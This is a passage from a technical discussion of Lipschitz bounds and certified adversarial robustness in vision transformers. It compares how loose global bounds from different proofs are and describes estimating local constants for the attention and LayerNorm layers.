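ViT-L had the highest accuracy under attack of any network in the table, although it should be the most fragile judging by its Lipschitz bound. An image would need a margin of about 2.2 to be certified on ViT-T and about 340 million on ViT-L. Gupta and Verma attribute the certified accuracies of zero to a very loose bound that grows with the network's depth and size. AutoAttack might lower the accuracies measured under PGD, but a certified accuracy of zero isn't evidence that an attack would succeed.

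Different proofs can also give different bounds for the same network. For the ViT-Base head discussed above, the formula from Hu and colleagues gives a bound of about 12 billion, while the one from Castin and colleagues gives 4,700. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, although earlier work had used 1. A difference between the bounds for a ViT with LN and a ViT with BN would therefore partly reflect how tight each proof's bound is.

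Local constants are more informative about a network's behavior on real images. Castin and colleagues estimated them for attention by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's Jacobian and its transpose, which converges to the direction that the layer magnifies most. Researchers could do the same for the attention layers of a ViT on test images. For LN, the standard deviation of each token already shows the local gain. Neither measurement would be a certificate, because the constant may be larger at a nearby input.
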